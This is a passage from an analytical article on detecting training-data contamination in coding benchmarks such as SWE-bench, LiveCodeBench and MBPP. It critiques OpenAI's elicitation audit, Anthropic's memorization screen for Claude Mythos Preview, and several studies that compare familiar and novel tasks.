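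A problem can also be routine without closely resembling any one earlier problem. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) argues that many of LiveCodeBench's LeetCode problems test quick implementation or knowledge of standard library functions, and that models may score highly on them without much reasoning. LeetCode supplied 235 of the 511 problems in LiveCodeBench's original collection.

Dates and similarity labels complement each other. Dates rule out verbatim copies without any search, even when the training corpus is secret. A similarity search among older public problems then shows which new items are reworkings. This search is much smaller than a search of a training corpus because it only has to cover published problems.

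### Windows of different difficulty

When a model scores lower on items from after its cutoff, those items may be harder. The mix of problems in a contest changes over time, and so do the kinds of bugs people report.

For contest problems, one solution is to compare old and new problems of the same difficulty. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* did this with Codeforces ratings, which reflect how well human contestants did on each problem. GPT-4's pass@1 fell between the earlier and later periods in every difficulty group, from 78.1% to 10.5% on the easiest problems, from 42.4% to 0.6% on the middle group and from 9.5% to 0.2% on the hardest. Jain and colleagues also label every LiveCodeBench problem as easy, medium or hard. *LiveCodeBench Pro* favors ratings that account for each problem's difficulty, because raw pass rates can mislead when some topics have harder problems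 than others.

GitHub issues have no such ratings, and scores on repository-level tasks can change a lot from one window to the next. The table compares five models that appear in both the January and February 2026 windows of SWE-rebench. The January scores come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*.

| Model | January | February | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
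| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 65.3% | +12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | +17.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

The same models all scored 12 to 21 points higher one month later. The February tasks may have been easier, but the benchmark's maintainers also changed the method that month. They removed a limit of 80 steps per task, stopped showing the models worked demonstrations, and gave them the names and descriptions of functions that some tests call directly. The published scores aren't enough to separate these effects. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 also shrank from 15.0 to 6.8 points, so even a comparison within one window depends on the window chosen.

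A drop in score from one window to the next could easily be mistaken for contamination when it may only be chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.5% in the December 2025 window and 46.7% in January, before the method changed. With about 50 tasks in each window, the difference between two windows has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance is enough to explain the drop, even if the model had never seen the December tasks.

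The SWE-rebench paper has a similar problem on a larger scale. It compares models' scores on fresh tasks with their scores on SWE-bench Verified and suggests that some of the older scores may be inflated. The two benchmarks contain different projects and kinds of issues, so a lower score on the newer one isn't enough to show inflation. SWE-bench-Live, another benchmark of recent GitHub issues, addresses the problem more directly. Its summary on Hugging Face describes an analysis that breaks results down by repository, issue age and difficulty.

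A control model would help separate difficulty from exposure. If a model's training cutoff is earlier than both windows, it can't have trained on either, so any change in its score must come from the tasks, the test method or chance. Suppose such a model drops from 50% to 45% while a newer model, trained on data from the first window's period, drops from 70% to 55%. If the tasks affect both models equally, they would account for about 5 points of the newer model's drop, and exposure might account for the other 10. This method only works if a leaderboard keeps testing old models on new tasks. SWE-rebench mostly doesn't, so its February table has 63 older entries without a score.

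## Removing tasks whose solutions look memorized

A model's own output can provide evidence of memorization when similarity and date filters don't work. A similarity filter needs a corpus to search, and a date filter needs tasks newer than the model, so neither works for testing a 2026 model with secret training data on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks all date from 2023 or earlier. If a model can write out a gold patch without seeing the repository, or if its solution repeats arbitrary details of the gold patch, such as the wording of a comment, it was probably trained on the patch. In early 2026, OpenAI looked for such evidence by questioning models about the tasks, and Anthropic did so by comparing models' solutions with the gold patches.

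### Questioning models about the tasks

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. For an audit published in February 2026, it used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out information about the task from the other model. It could change its approach after each answer, rewrite the other model's general instructions, or supply the opening words of the reply. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".

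GPT-5 could reveal the answer it is meant to elicit, so a second judge checked the strong cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI published neither the number of such tasks nor a score that excludes them, so readers can't use the audit to correct a model's score.

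The three main examples also differ in strength, and the best evidence comes from Gemini 3 Flash. The task is to stop Django, a web framework, from accepting usernames that end in a line break. Given only the task's ID, the model wrote both changed lines of the gold patch with the correct line numbers.

A model can apparently remember the text of a fix and still get the task wrong. GPT-5.2 received a task's ID and part of its description, and produced the two lines that the gold patch adds to Django's login code. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the lines in the wrong place. They make the login fail if no username is given, so they need to come after the code that looks for a substitute, such as an email address, as they do in the gold patch. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, which would break logins on sites that use email addresses.

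Claude Opus 4.5 quoted six lines of code and comments from astropy, an astronomy library, without a mistake, but the gold patch for this task deletes those lines. They were in the public project before the fix, and any model that attempts the task receives them as part of the repository. Quoting them is good evidence that the model trained on astropy's code but weak evidence that it had seen the fix.

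OpenAI also ran this procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch. This may be partly because SWE-bench Pro's patches are longer, which makes them harder to reproduce in full.

The audit has no control group. Running the same 15 turns on tasks from after the models' training cutoffs would show how often the judges find "strong" contamination where there can't be any. Even a perfect audit would only show that a model had seen the solution, because a model that can recite a patch after 15 turns of prompting may not use that memory when it solves the task normally.

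### Anthropic's screen of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners for cybersecurity work, reports large gains over Claude Opus 4.6 on three benchmarks of repository-level tasks. Anthropic examined the solutions that models wrote during the test itself.

| Benchmark | Tasks analyzed | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead |
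| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |

All three benchmarks take their tasks from public projects. Anthropic removes benchmark material from its training data but still found signs of memorization in all three. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. This case is hard to classify because the model had apparently solved the task before it copied anything.

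To test whether memorization explains the gains, Anthropic screened the solutions of Mythos Preview and two older models, Opus 4.6 and a Claude Sonnet model (the text names version 4.5 in one place and 4.6 elsewhere):

1. An auditor, itself a Claude model, compares each patch with the gold patch and gives a probability from 0 to 1 that the solution is memorized. It looks for signs such as copied code where other approaches were possible, or comments with the same distinctive wording. Its instructions are to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
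2. A simpler rule flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the gold patch.
3. If any attempt by any of the models is flagged, the task is removed for all of them.
4. Anthropic rescores every model on the remaining tasks, and repeats this for every threshold on the auditor's probability.

At a threshold of 1, the filter removes no tasks, so the scores equal the headline scores in the table above. Those headline scores therefore include the tasks that Anthropic suspects were memorized.

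Anthropic uses 0.7 as its reference threshold and describes it as deliberately sensitive. At this setting, the filter removes 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrows by at most 3.5 percentage points. Mythos Preview keeps a substantial lead at all thresholds, although the curves become unstable at the strictest settings, where fewer than about 30 tasks remain. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement.

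A narrowing of 3.5 points from removing a small share of the tasks means the lead on those tasks was much larger, because the full lead is a weighted average of the lead on the flagged tasks and the lead on the rest. If the filter removed 15% of the tasks, the lead was about 23 points larger on the flagged tasks than on the others (3.5/0.15). If it removed only 8%, the difference was about 44 points.

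The older models' scores also suggest that the flagged tasks are different. As the filter loosens and flagged tasks return, these scores fall while Mythos Preview's stays about the same. The older models therefore do worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest. Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder flagged tasks, which the older models couldn't solve on their own.

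Anthropic calls its removal rule conservative against Mythos Preview because it also removes tasks that only the older models may have memorized. This may lower Mythos Preview's score, but it can increase its lead. For example, if one model solves 450 of 500 tasks and another solves 400, the lead is 50 tasks, or 10.0 percentage points. If the filter removes 50 tasks that both solved, the lead is still 50 tasks but rises to 11.1 points because only 450 tasks remain. Anthropic doesn't report how many flags came from each model, so readers can't tell how much this matters.

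### A lead that survives every threshold

Anthropic considers the result robust because it holds at every threshold. This is reassuring only if the auditor can detect memorized solutions. If the auditor assigned probabilities at random, the lead would also stay about the same at every threshold, until too few tasks remained.

A less extreme example shows how an imperfect detector can produce the pattern Anthropic describes. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks. An old model and a new one can both solve the same 600 without memorized solutions. The new model has also memorized the solutions to 200 others, and neither model can solve the last 200. The new model scores 80% and the old one 60%, so memorization explains the whole lead.

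Now suppose that the detector gives memorized solutions somewhat higher probabilities than honest ones, but with a lot of overlap. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, it removes 50 of the memorized tasks, 40 of those that both models solve and 10 of those that neither solves. With similarly invented numbers for two stricter thresholds, the results look like this:

| Threshold | Tasks left | Memorized tasks left | New model | Old model | Lead |
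| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 200 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 150 | 78.9% | 62.2% | 16.7 |
| 0.3 | 750 | 100 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 450 | 50 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 11.1 |

Filtering at a threshold of 0.7 removes 10% of the tasks and narrows the new model's lead by 3.3 points. As the filter loosens and tasks return, the new model's score stays nearly flat and the old model's score falls, but the lead is substantial at every threshold. These results match Anthropic's description, even though the two models are equally good at solving tasks honestly.

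The example works because the detector misses 150 of the 200 memorized solutions at the reference threshold. Anthropic's figures allow a similar calculation for the real benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, the full lead is about 178 tasks. After filtering at 0.7, at least 85% of the tasks remain, and the lead on them is still at least 20.9 points, or about 130 tasks. If memorization explained the entire lead, the screen would have had to miss about 73% of it (130/178). The same calculation gives about 62% for SWE-bench Verified and 54% for SWE-bench Multilingual.

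Whether memorization could explain the whole lead therefore depends mostly on the screen's recall, which is the share of memorized solutions it catches. If recall at 0.7 is well above 27%, memorization can't explain the whole lead on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect but doesn't give their error rates.

Even a careful auditor could have low recall. A model can remember which file to change and what the fix does, then write the code differently, with new names and comments. The auditor looks for copied text, so it would probably give such a patch a low probability of being memorized, even though exposure to the gold patch helped the model. This is contamination without memorization in the strict sense, and comparing patches will not reliably detect it.

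Researchers could measure recall by training a model on the gold patches of a randomly chosen half of the tasks, then having the auditor examine its solutions. The share of newly solved tasks that the auditor flags would directly estimate recall. The estimate might be too high for ordinary models, because deliberate training on the gold patches probably leads to more literal copying than a few chance appearances in a large corpus. Researchers could test how much this matters by varying the number of times each patch appears in training.

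The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate. The auditor could examine patches for tasks whose fixes appeared after a model's training cutoff, where copying is impossible, or patches from programmers who have never seen the fix. Even a small false-alarm rate adds up over many attempts. Anthropic averages its scores over five attempts per task. If it audited five attempts from each of three models, every task had 15 chances to be flagged. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per patch and independent errors, the screen would flag 14% of the tasks even if no model had memorized anything. The errors are probably not independent, since models often arrive at the same natural fix, so the real share would be lower. The 8–15% that Anthropic removed could therefore contain many memorized tasks or few.

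I would not read the simulation as evidence that Mythos Preview's gains are fake.

Memorization could explain the entire lead only if the screen missed most memorized solutions, even at a setting chosen to be sensitive. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also come from the same company, which presumably trained them on much of the same public code. The lead is largest on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found less contamination in other models, but SWE-bench Verified left less room for improvement because Opus 4.6 had failed only 19.2% of its tasks. Mythos Preview's gain equals 68% of Opus 4.6's failure rate on Verified and 52% on Pro.

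### Honest solutions that match the gold patch

Unlike a corpus search, a screen based on the model's solutions selects on the outcome. A patch that closely matches the gold patch will nearly always pass the tests, so the screen mostly removes tasks that the model solved. This lowers the score even if the model has memorized nothing.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks without having memorized any solutions, and 10 of its solutions happen to match the gold patch. If the screen removes those 10 tasks, the model has solved 70 of the remaining 90, and its score falls from 80% to 77.8%. A reader who expects memorization could easily mistake the drop for confirmation. Removing 10 tasks at random would leave the score at 80% on average.

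Such matches are common when there is one natural way to fix a bug. In the Django task about line breaks in usernames, for example, the gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns, because `$` in Python also matches just before a final line break. A programmer who knows this and has never seen the fix may well write the same two lines. The auditor is instructed to discount unavoidable similarities, which should help here, but it will then also miss a model that recalled the lines from memory. OpenAI's questioning is the better test for this task, because Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix without being told what the bug was.

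Selection on the outcome also affects the lead of one model over another. Suppose that the screen removes 15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, all of them tasks that Mythos Preview solved honestly, and that Opus 4.6 does as well on these as on the other tasks that Mythos Preview solved. The effect then depends on how far the two models solve the same tasks:

- If Mythos Preview solves everything that Opus 4.6 solves, Opus 4.6 passes 69% of the removed tasks (53.4/77.8), and the lead narrows by 1.2 points.
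- If the two models' successes are unrelated, Opus 4.6 passes 53.4% of them, and the lead narrows by 3.9 points.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, so solutions that match without having been memorized could account for much of a 3.5-point narrowing. The size of the narrowing is therefore poor evidence either for or against memorization.

The falling scores of the older models are harder to explain this way. In both cases above, Opus 4.6 does at least as well on the removed tasks as on the whole benchmark, so adding those tasks back should raise its score or leave it unchanged. Anthropic found that its score falls. The screen must therefore be picking out tasks that are unusually hard for Opus 4.6, as we would expect if Mythos Preview had memorized some of them. Another explanation, which doesn't involve memorization, is that hard tasks tend to have longer gold patches, which give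 a capable model more text to match by chance. Comparing flagged and unflagged tasks with gold patches of similar length would help separate these explanations.

A corpus filter avoids selection on the outcome because an item's similarity to the corpus doesn't depend on whether the model solves it. Developers could get a similar benefit by using other models to choose the tasks. For example, they could remove tasks on which older models appear to have copied the gold patch, then score a new model on the rest. This would miss tasks that only the new model has memorized, but the new model's own successes would no longer determine which tasks count.

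### Tests that do not compare patches

Anthropic's other argument is that Mythos Preview also improved on internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training corpus. If the gains there are of similar size, they are better evidence than the threshold sweep, because they don't depend on a detector. But the SWE-bench analysis gives neither the names of these benchmarks nor the scores, so readers can't check the comparison.

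A public competition provides similar evidence. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place in March, after the model's training cutoff. Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Two of the three judges were Anthropic models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no problems in 58 of the 60 solutions. The new model is therefore very likely much better at hard reasoning in general, but this result doesn't establish how much of a 24-point gain on repository-level tasks is due to skill.

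Anthropic checked other benchmarks in the same system card for memorization without comparing solutions. For CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, it searched its training data for the benchmark's text and found most of the question-answer pairs. It then changed the questions or images for 100 items so that the correct answer was different but the difficulty was about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the changed items than on the originals, which suggests that memorized answers contributed little to their original scores.

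Rewriting is harder for repository-level tasks. Each new version needs a different bug, a different fix and tests that distinguish the two, in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The search of the training data would be easier to repeat for these tasks. Anthropic has the corpus, and a count of the gold patches in it would show which tasks were exposed without anyone having to judge the model's solutions. The SWE-bench analysis mentions that Anthropic cleaned the corpus but gives no such count.

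Another method is to withhold what the model needs to solve the task honestly. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Without web access or time to reason, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of its answers were long and contained real deduction, so Anthropic considers 15.1%, the share of questions it answered correctly with short answers, a better upper limit on memorization. For a repository-level task, the equivalent would be asking for the patch without providing the repository. A model whose patch passes the tests has almost certainly seen the project's code, and if the fix has arbitrary details, it has probably seen the fix too.

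(For MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with images, Anthropic found many of the images in its training data and saw no good way to rewrite a representative sample. It left the score out of the system card.)

### From a full analysis to a footnote

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 about a week after the Mythos Preview card. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic says that its memorization screens flagged some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds when those tasks are excluded. The footnote doesn't give a threshold, the number of flagged tasks or any filtered scores.

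The headline scores very likely include the flagged tasks, though the footnote doesn't state this outright. The footnote describes the exclusion as a separate check, and the headline scores for Mythos Preview included all tasks. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a post on a personal blog, gives the same interpretation and criticizes Anthropic for reporting 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without a filtered score.

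The blogger's main complaint is about comparisons with GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%. According to the post, OpenAI pointed out Anthropic's signs of memorization when it released GPT-5.5 but did not disclose whether its own model showed them too. The blogger concludes that Opus 4.7's lead of 5.7 points isn't real. That goes too far, because the published figures allow either model to be ahead on the unflagged tasks. If the screen removed 15% of the tasks, the upper bound for Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 had solved all of them, its score would fall to 58.0%. GPT-5.5's score on the same remaining tasks could be anywhere from 51.3%, if it had also solved all the removed tasks, to 68.9%, if it had solved none. Item-by-item results for both models would settle the question.

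Later publications contain even less about memorization screening. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. For screening, it refers readers to the analysis of Mythos Preview. That analysis describes the method, but it covers an earlier model and so doesn't show how many of Mythos 5's solutions looked memorized. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 96.0% and 79.2% on the same benchmarks, and its SWE-bench section doesn't mention a screen.

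Anthropic also changed how it describes SWE-bench Pro. In April, the Mythos Preview card said the benchmark had "no public ground-truth leakage", although it also reported signs of memorization on SWE-bench Pro. The June and July cards describe the leakage as "reduced", which fits the evidence better.

The Opus 5 card does include a newer kind of evidence. DeepSWE v1.1 is a set of 113 long software tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. The order of the models on it differs from their order on SWE-bench Pro:

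| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 69.7% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 68.8% | −10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59.0% | −10.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% | +8.1 |

All three Claude models score about 10 points lower on the new tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 8 points higher. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and trails it by 3.9 on DeepSWE. Even if we treat the scores as independent samples, this 18.5-point swing has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

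Memorization of SWE-bench Pro by the Claude models would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the kinds of work the two benchmarks contain or in how the models were tested. Anthropic generally takes competitors' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards, where the test setup may differ. The scores on FrontierBench, a recent set of 74 difficult tasks, are inconclusive. Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 43.3% to 34.4%, a smaller lead than on SWE-bench Pro, while Fable 5 (33.8%) and Opus 4.8 (21.1%) score below GPT-5.6 Sol.

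## Whether exposure explains higher scores on familiar tasks

Models usually score higher on benchmark items that resemble published code. Concluding that exposure caused the difference takes two premises:

1. The labels track exposure: the model trained on matches for the items labelled familiar, but not for the items labelled novel.
2. Familiar and novel items are otherwise alike, for example in difficulty, clarity and the quality of their tests.

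If both are true, the gap between the two scores measures the effect of exposure. Neither is safe to assume.

### Wrong labels

Random errors in labelling items as familiar or novel make the gap between their scores look too small. Suppose exposure raises a model's pass rate from 30% to 60%, but one in five labels of each kind is wrong. The items labelled familiar then score 54% and the items labelled novel score 36%, so a true effect of 30 points is measured as 18.

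False matches on easy items make the score gap between familiar and unfamiliar items look too large. Short programs often match training data by accident, and they also tend to be easy to write. One MBPP item asks for the closest number below n, and its solution returns n − 1. The match from the Pile that Riddell and colleagues show is a function named parent, probably the start of a longer formula. A model could therefore do better on the "familiar" items without having seen a solution to any of them.

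Solution length may not matter much for MBPP as a whole. Riddell and colleagues plotted the length of each reference solution against the solution's similarity to the Stack and against StarCoderBase's results, and saw no correlation with either.

### Common code may also be easy

Familiar and novel items can differ in difficulty even when they are labeled correctly. Programmers often write a function that returns the larger of two numbers because it is short and useful. Many copies are online as a result, but the function would also be easy to write for a model that had seen none of them.

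Riddell and colleagues ranked each benchmark's items by the average similarity of their ten closest matches, then compared the top and bottom tenths (50 items each for MBPP and 16 each for HumanEval).

| Benchmark and model | Most similar 10% | Least similar 10% | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP, StarCoderBase | 72.0% | 22.0% | 50.0 |
| MBPP, Pythia | 40.0% | 8.0% | 32.0 |
| MBPP, CodeGen-NL | 48.0% | 6.0% | 42.0 |
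| HumanEval, StarCoderBase | 75.0% | 31.3% | 43.7 |
| HumanEval, Pythia | 56.3% | 0.0% | 56.3 |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-NL | 62.5% | 0.0% | 62.5 |

(One of their tables gives Pythia's gap on MBPP as 42.0, but the two rates differ by 32.0.)

These gaps are large, but they would also appear if common code were easier. To separate the two explanations, Riddell and colleagues looked at how models trained on other data scored on the same items. If the 104 MBPP items with a perfect match in the Stack are easy, CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, should also do well on them.

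| MBPP items | StarCoderBase | CodeGen-NL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 104 with a perfect match in the Stack | 71.2% | 11.5% |
| The other 396 | 33.8% | 21.7% |

CodeGen-NL did about 10 points worse on these items, with a standard error of less than 4 points. Pythia and the other CodeGen-NL models mostly did worse on them too. The items are therefore not easy for every model, which is good evidence that StarCoderBase's training data helped it. This doesn't show what kind of training data helped. StarCoderBase was trained on far more Python than CodeGen-NL, so it may have learned the idioms in these solutions from thousands of other programs.

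The reverse comparison is less clear. CodeGen-NL passed 9 (50%) of the 18 MBPP items with a perfect match in the Pile and 18.5% of the rest. StarCoderBase also did better on these 18 items than on the rest (55.6% to 41.1%), although its own corpus had a match for only a few of them. The items may therefore be somewhat easier, but with only 18 of them the 55.6% has a standard error of 12 points, and the smaller StarCoderBase-7B did slightly worse on them than on the rest.

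Too many HumanEval items have matches in both corpora for this test to work. The published rates imply that StarCoderBase passed at least 12 of the 16 items with a perfect match in both corpora, but at most 8 of the 15 with a perfect match only in the Stack. All 31 have a perfect match in the Stack, its training corpus, so whether an item was seen or unseen doesn't explain the difference. Code that appears in both corpora probably has more copies in each, and it may also be easier. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the benefit of similar training data is independent of difficulty. Their MBPP results support this much better than their HumanEval results do.

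A more direct check is to compare familiar and novel tasks of the same difficulty. *BenchChecker* (2026) gives scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after removing tasks with a seen gold patch, grouped by how long a fix should take a programmer. One of the ten leading submissions is the coding agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed. Subtracting its scores after removal from its scores before gives separate results for familiar and novel tasks.

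| Estimated time for the fix | Seen patches | Unseen patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 121 of 137 (88.3%) | 48 of 57 (84.2%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 132 of 170 (77.6%) | 73 of 91 (80.2%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 10 of 17 (58.8%) | 9 of 25 (36.0%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 264 of 326 (81.0%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

The agent scored 6.3 points higher on tasks with seen patches, but those tasks were also easier. Only 6% of them were expected to take more than an hour, compared with 15% of the others. If the unseen tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the seen ones, the agent would score 79.1% on them and the gap would shrink to 1.9 points. Difficulty therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap. The original 6.3-point gap also has a standard error of about 4 points, so this one submission gives little evidence of any benefit from exposure.

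*BenchChecker* also examined 30 tasks that the leading submissions consistently failed even though the models had seen the patch. In 16 of these tasks, the models didn't find the code that needed changing, which the issue usually doesn't identify.

### Naming the right file without seeing the project

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models can name the file that needs fixing when given only the user's report and the project's name. Leading models, including OpenAI's o3, named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. Those outside projects were popular ones such as NumPy and PyTorch, which models have probably also trained on.

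Liang and colleagues reason that real coding skill should produce similar results on comparable tasks, so an unusually high score on one benchmark suggests memorization. This assumes that the items are otherwise alike. In support, they note that SWE-bench Verified and a C# benchmark have similar average numbers of files per project and similar average report lengths. But these averages don't establish that the right file is equally easy to guess in both benchmarks. A model that has learned Django's layout may identify the file that checks usernames even if the fix was not in its training data.

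Yang and colleagues re-examined this result in October 2026 by pairing SWE-bench tasks with other fixes from the same project:

1. They drew 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.
2. For each task, they looked for an accepted bug fix that isn't in SWE-bench. The two fixes could differ by at most a year in date, one changed file, and 200 words in the length of the report. They also matched the pairs on the size of the patch and similar features. One task had no suitable partner, which left 199 pairs.
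3. They removed both members of a pair if either report gave away the name of a file to fix. This happened in 63 of the SWE-bench reports and 57 of the others, and it cost 98 pairs. They dropped one more pair because both fixes addressed the same underlying issue.
4. They asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to name up to three files for each task in the remaining 100 pairs, without any tools.

An answer was correct if at least one of the named files was among those the developers had changed.

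| Model | SWE-bench tasks | Paired fixes | Gap (95% interval) | Gap if every project counts equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10.0 (−3.0 to 23.0) | 10.9 (−11.6 to 33.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7.0 (−7.0 to 21.0) | 8.1 (−7.9 to 24.0) |

Both models did better on the SWE-bench tasks, but the intervals for these gaps all included zero. A third analysis, which allowed for chance in the choice of both projects and pairs, gave similarly wide intervals. When only GPT-4.1's first guess counted, its gap was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30. But this was a secondary measure, and its interval included zero when every project counted equally.

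The study is too small to show whether exposure explains higher scores on familiar tasks. Its interval for GPT-4.1 implies a standard error of 6.6 points, so detecting a true gap of 10 points 80% of the time would take about 350 pairs. Even using all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would leave only about 250 pairs if screening again removed half.

The comparison has two biases that work in opposite directions, and a larger sample wouldn't remove them. The paired fixes are also public and older than GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have trained on them. That would make the gap too small, possibly zero even if the model had memorized everything. People also selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions, but nobody did this for the paired fixes. Clearer descriptions make the right file easier to guess, which would widen the gap without any memorization.

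The screening also changed which tasks the result applies to. The SWE-bench reports that were kept averaged 172 words, while the excluded ones averaged 328. Sphinx supplied 22% of the kept pairs but 8% of the excluded ones.

The 10-point gap is smaller than the 23-point gap between Liang and colleagues' two figures, but the two gaps aren't comparable because the studies used different tasks, models and scoring. The newer study shows that the advantage on SWE-bench is uncertain when the comparison tasks come from the same projects, but it doesn't refute the older study.

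### A scorer that missed most reproduced fixes

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models reproduce the developers' code. They deleted the functions that the gold patch changes, gave the model the rest of the file and the issue, and asked it to write the missing functions. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's answer that also appear in the developers' code. This share reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks and at most 18% on other benchmarks.

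Shared runs can come from memory of the fix or from familiarity with a project's names and conventions. Yang and colleagues therefore built a stricter scorer for their own version of the test. It counts an answer as reproduced only if it contains a whole line that the gold patch adds, with at least 8 tokens and 30 characters. Many patches have no such line, so the researchers could use only 42 of the 199 pairs. The scorer flagged 3 of the 168 answers.

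Two of the researchers checked the scorer by reading 83 answers without knowing which came from SWE-bench tasks. They agreed that five contained details specific to the real patch. The scorer had flagged three answers, only one of which was among the five. Its estimated sensitivity, the share of reproduced fixes that it flags, was 0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (interval 0% to 84%) and 19% for GPT-4.1 (1% to 91%). The intervals are wide because there were so few reproduced fixes to test it on.

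Yang and colleagues decided before seeing the models' answers that they would draw conclusions from this test only if the scorer passed validation. It failed, so they left open whether models reproduce SWE-bench fixes more often than other fixes. Without the check, 3 flags in 168 answers could easily have been mistaken for proof that reproduction is rare. Anthropic's screen of Mythos Preview needs the same kind of check, since its error rates are unpublished.

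Cruder measures of word overlap hardly differed within the pairs. The share of the gold patch's four-word runs that GPT-4.1 reproduced was 2.1 points lower on SWE-bench tasks than on the paired fixes, with an interval from −12.8 to 8.7 points. Liang and colleagues used a different measure, and nobody has validated this one as a test of memory. Still, the result raises the possibility that much of the difference they found came from comparing different projects.

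### Disguising the project

Another way to make familiar and novel tasks alike is to use the same task in its original form and in disguise. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified and gave four models the same bugs to fix. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug. For example, Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They ran the projects' tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and still had the bug.

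The disguise lowered the models' pass rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points, with renaming lowering them the most. The models also took more steps, and they spent over 80% of the extra steps exploring the project. Good names help anyone who reads code, so the disguise could have made the tasks harder even for a model that had never seen them. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised tasks from the March 2026 window of SWE-rebench, which are newer than the models. Pass rates on those tasks stayed the same, although the models again needed more steps.

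Comparing scores on the same tasks with and without disguise gives better evidence of a familiarity effect than comparing different tasks. But recent monthly windows of SWE-rebench have had only about 50 tasks, so a 6-point drop would be three tasks. The disguise also hides the project as well as the fix. A model that does worse after Django's names disappear may have relied on knowing Django, as an experienced Django developer would, rather than on having seen the patch.

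The same study shows how much estimates of exposure depend on what counts as a sign of it. Before the main experiment, the researchers revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether the model produced details they hadn't yet given. They found clear evidence of leakage for over 65% of tasks with every model. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it might do from general knowledge of the project. At the strictest level, where the model recalled actual patch or test content, they report only that the share exceeded 18%.

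### Removing similar training data

The most direct test is to change the training data and keep the benchmark fixed. If two copies of a model differ only in whether they trained on the close matches, item difficulty can't explain a difference between their scores. Retraining a large model for this test would be very expensive, but the test is practical for fine-tuning, where a finished model gets a small amount of extra training.

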